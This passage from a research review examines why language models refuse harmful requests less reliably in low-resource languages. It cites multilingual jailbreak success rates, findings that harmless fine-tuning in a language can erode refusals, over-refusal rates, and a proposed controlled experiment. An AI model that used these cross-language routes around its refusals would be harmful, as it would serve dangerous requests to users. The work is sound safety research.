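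More recent work has refined these predictions. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) predicts loss from each language's share and uses the prediction to choose the best mix. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) checked whether such predictions hold for a mix they were not fitted to. It trained small models on two sets of 12 languages, one more varied in script, family and region than the other.

All of these studies measure loss, which alone is weak evidence about refusal. A model with a lower loss in Swahili predicts all kinds of Swahili text better, including harmful text. Shen and colleagues' results for the pretrained Llama 2 suggest that being better at a language isn't enough to make a model refuse harmful requests. It could, however, make later safety training work better.

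### One safety dataset on five pretrained models

*How I Aligned Your Model* comes closest to a direct test. It applied its template-based safety data to several pretrained models that had not yet had their developers' safety training. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail. The first four columns of figures show results after supervised training on the safety data alone, and the last shows results after DPO as well.

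| Pretrained model | English (%) | High-resource (%) | Medium-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) | Low-resource, after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.6 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

After supervised training, Olmo has the widest gaps, about 4 to 6 points in every tier. Its developers built it mainly for English, so this fits the pretraining view. Llama fits it less well, because its low-resource gap is about one point even though, according to Longpre and colleagues, only 8% of Llama 3's pretraining tokens were not in English. A small share of a very large corpus may be enough text.

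Results for single languages are more suggestive. The team also trained the finished chat versions of three of these models on the safety data, which included Amharic. The attack success rate on HarmBench requests translated into Amharic fell from 31.8% to 1.3% in Apertus 8B and from 15.3% to 3.6% in Llama, but rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Olmo. The safety data seem to have failed in Olmo because the model has very little ability in Amharic.

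Olmo's 23.1% may rest on very few answers, though. For at least one language, fewer than 30 of its replies could be graded, and 3 unsafe answers out of 13, or 6 out of 26, would round to that figure. If that language was Amharic, Olmo's main problem was probably that it failed to write sensible replies.

The five models also differ in many ways besides their language shares, including size, tokeniser and the quality of their training text. Their safety training differed slightly too. The team trained Llama and Olmo on a sample of the data it used for Apertus, and with different software. The DPO pairs came from each model's own answers, so every model had a different set.

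The pretrained Qwen3.5 already refused many requests before any of this training. It gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% of the non-English MultiJail requests and refused 27.9% of the requests in OR-Bench, the over-refusal test, compared with 2.1% to 3.6% for the other four pretrained models. Qwen3.5's pretraining text probably contained many examples of an assistant refusing. If so, some of the apparent effect of pretraining is really the effect of early safety training.

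### Why finished models can't separate the two stages

Comparing finished models is even less informative. Suppose one model has 40% non-English pretraining data and safety examples in 40 languages, while another has 8% and safety examples in eight. If the first is safer in Swahili, either the pretraining data or the safety examples could be the reason. Developers who care about a language tend to collect more of both kinds of data, and adding more models to the comparison won't help much if nearly all of them follow this pattern.

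Meta published the 8% figure for its Llama models but not how it divided their safety data among languages, so the effect of the pretraining mix can't be separated from that of safety training. The same is true of Aya's low rates of harmful answers after safety training, because the model had broad language coverage at both stages.

Comparing languages within one model avoids some of these difficulties. In the single-language RefusEU runs, for example, training in Latvian or Lithuanian transferred worst to other languages, and models trained in other languages tended to do worst on requests in these two. This supports the view that the gaps originate in pretraining, but the two languages also differ from the others in grammar and tokenisation, and the model that generated the RefusEU data may have been weaker in them.

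### Harmless fine-tuning in nine languages

If a lack of safety data in a language is dangerous, training a model on ordinary text in that language should sometimes make it less safe. To test this, Hawkins and colleagues took 1,000 harmless English examples of requests and answers, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time, repeating each run three times. They measured safety with the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench, in English and in the fine-tuning language. Native speakers had reviewed the translated requests.

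These are the rates of compliance with harmful requests for the smallest model in each family:

| Model | Fine-tuned in | English requests, before (%) | English requests, after (%) | Same-language requests, before (%) | Same-language requests, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
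| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 69.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

The same Hindi examples made Gemma much less safe and Qwen apparently much safer. In Llama, they raised compliance in English and lowered it in Hindi. So training on a language has no fixed effect on safety, even when the content is the same.

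However, Qwen's improvement is doubtful because the model also complied less with harmless English requests after fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was breaking down. The larger models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, changed less overall. But Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests after training in Portuguese, while fine-tuning in English hardly changed its compliance with English requests.

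Damage to general ability doesn't explain most of these shifts, because compliance often changed while scores on a short knowledge test stayed much the same. The size of the change inside the model doesn't explain them either. In five of the six models, fine-tuning in English caused the largest change in the activations that separate harmful from harmless requests, yet it often left compliance nearly unchanged. Smaller changes in these activations accompanied more compliance in both Llama models and more refusals in the larger Gemma and Qwen models.

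Hawkins and colleagues could relate these patterns to pretraining only indirectly, since the developers don't publish how much of each language they train on. They instead used a ranking of languages by available data, which correlated significantly with the change in compliance on same-language requests in two of the six models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their fine-tuning was also a poor substitute for pretraining, because a thousand short examples can disrupt a model's existing behavior in Hindi without teaching it much Hindi. The study is better evidence about the risk of adapting a finished model than about the effect of a larger share of Hindi in pretraining.

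### Continued pretraining for a new language

Adapting a model to a new language usually requires continued pretraining, which means training it on much more text. ALMA was adapted this way, though Shen and colleagues measured safety in languages other than those added to ALMA. Later projects have added low-resource languages, but their published results cover ability far more than refusal of harmful requests.

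Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, adapted finished chat models to Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. They used up to 250,000 web documents per language and no example conversations. They first added about 10,000 tokens for the new language to the vocabulary. Without such tokens, Qwen2.5 needs 3.48 times as many steps to process an Amharic text. They then continued pretraining, changing only the parts of the network closest to the input and output.

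Training a chat model on plain text can make it lose its ability to follow instructions and, presumably, its ability to refuse harmful requests. To prevent this, Yamaguchi and colleagues blended the adapted model's parameters with the original's and restored the original parameters for the tokens that mark conversation turns. The resulting model consistently outperformed the original chat model on tests in the new language, including three described as safety tests. Those three cover truthfulness, toxicity and implicit hate speech, and none measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

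Zamir and colleagues also used blending for Chichewa and Māori. They started from a pretrained model $G$ and its finished chat version $G_{\text{chat}}$, and trained a separate expert $E$ on the new language. They then combined the parameters:

$$M = G + a\,(G_{\text{chat}} - G) + b\,(E - G)$$

The first bracket contains what the developer's later training added, including refusals, and the second contains what the expert learned about the language. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set how much of each goes into the final model. The two resulting models scored about 12% higher on average than strong multilingual models across 12 capability tests, and the versions with 4 billion parameters beat a Gemma model about seven times their size.

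Zamir and colleagues expect this method to preserve the original model's safety behaviour without further training. Even if it does, it would also preserve the safety gap. If the chat model rarely refused in Chichewa, there are few Chichewa refusals to preserve. The merged model also understands Chichewa far better, which could make its unsafe answers more useful or let its English refusals transfer. Testing the models before and after with harmful requests written in Chichewa would show which happens, and would take very few resources compared with the training.

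For now, it is safest to assume that any such adaptation needs new safety tests. Lemofouet and colleagues reach the same conclusion for African languages, based on the experiment in which harmless training on new languages weakened refusals.

### Evidence that pretraining content affects later behaviour

Studies unrelated to language show that pretraining can have a lasting effect on safety. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their pretraining data. When about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, the pretrained model chose the harmful of two actions in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained without those documents. After identical later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9%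 and 34%. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless data nearly quadrupled the attack success rate against ordinary models but barely raised it against models with safety-focused pretraining.

These results make it plausible that the language mix of pretraining matters too, but they don't show that it does, because both studies changed what the text was about. Increasing the share of ordinary Swahili web pages would not add text specifically about refusing. The content of pretraining can also affect behavior unexpectedly. After the later training, a model pretrained on extra documents about badly behaved AI chose harmful actions less often than the model without them.

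### An experiment that would separate the causes

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* describes pretraining coverage and safety-training coverage as distinct, untested mechanisms and calls for controlled comparisons of them. The simplest comparison would train four models, one for each combination of two pretraining mixes and two safety-data mixes.

Korean would be a good language for this experiment, even though it isn't low-resource. There is enough Korean text to make the language scarce in one model's training data and plentiful in another's with little repetition, and it's easy to find native speakers to write and grade the tests. One pretraining mix could be 0.1% Korean and the other 10%, with English making up the rest and both mixes having the same total number of tokens. Researchers would then train one copy of each model on 10,000 English safety examples, and another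 copy on 5,000 English examples and 5,000 Korean ones written by native speakers.

The tests would need harmful requests written in Korean, harmless requests that resemble them, and a check that the model understood each one. The table gives the safety gap each explanation predicts, counting only intelligible answers.

| Explanation | 0.1% Korean, English safety data | 0.1% Korean, mixed safety data | 10% Korean, English safety data | 10% Korean, mixed safety data |
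|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few languages in safety training | wide | narrow | wide | narrow |
| Too little text in pretraining | wide | wide | narrower | narrow |
| Harm recognised but not acted on | wide | narrow | wide | narrow |
| Errors of translation and testing | narrow | narrow | narrow | narrow |

The second column of results is the most informative because it shows whether good safety data can work when the model knows little Korean. The third column shows whether English refusals transfer better to a language the model knows well. If translation and testing errors cause most of the measured gap, the gap should be small in all four models with these tests but reappear when researchers use machine-translated requests and automatic grading.

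Two of the explanations predict the same pattern of refusals, so distinguishing them requires looking inside the models. Aziz and colleagues would expect the harmfulness score to separate harmful from harmless Korean requests even in the model pretrained on 0.1% Korean and given only English safety data. If the score separated them well only after Korean safety training, the missing safety data would have affected the model's recognition of harmful requests as well as its refusals. If the separation improved mainly with more Korean pretraining, that would support the pretraining explanation.

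The actual result would probably be mixed. Suppose the gaps, in the order of the table, were 40, 30, 25 and 5 points. Korean safety data would then have narrowed the gap by 10 points in the models pretrained on little Korean and by 20 points in those pretrained on more. More Korean pretraining would have narrowed it by 15 points even without Korean safety data. Pretraining and safety training would both matter, and each safety example would have about twice the effect in a model that knew Korean well.

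With equal totals, the model with more Korean is trained on about 10% less English. *Double Trouble* (2026), a study of models trained on English and one other language, controlled for this difference by matching the English-only model to the bilingual model in two ways, first on total training steps and then on English training steps. The same could be done here by training another model with 0.1% Korean and stopping once it had seen as much English as the model with more Korean.

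The general instruction data also need to be balanced across languages. Yoon and colleagues gave each of their six languages an equal share of these data, because otherwise a gap between languages could have come from the instruction data instead of the safety data.

The four models would need only two pretraining runs, or three with the extra control, because researchers can copy each pretrained model before safety training. Each run by Tice and colleagues used about 550 billion tokens and took roughly 20,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips, which a large laboratory or a public computing centre could provide. They found that adding their documents only in the last 10% of pretraining achieved most of the benefit. If the same is true of a language, researchers could start from one existing model and add the Korean text at the end, using about a tenth of the computing time.
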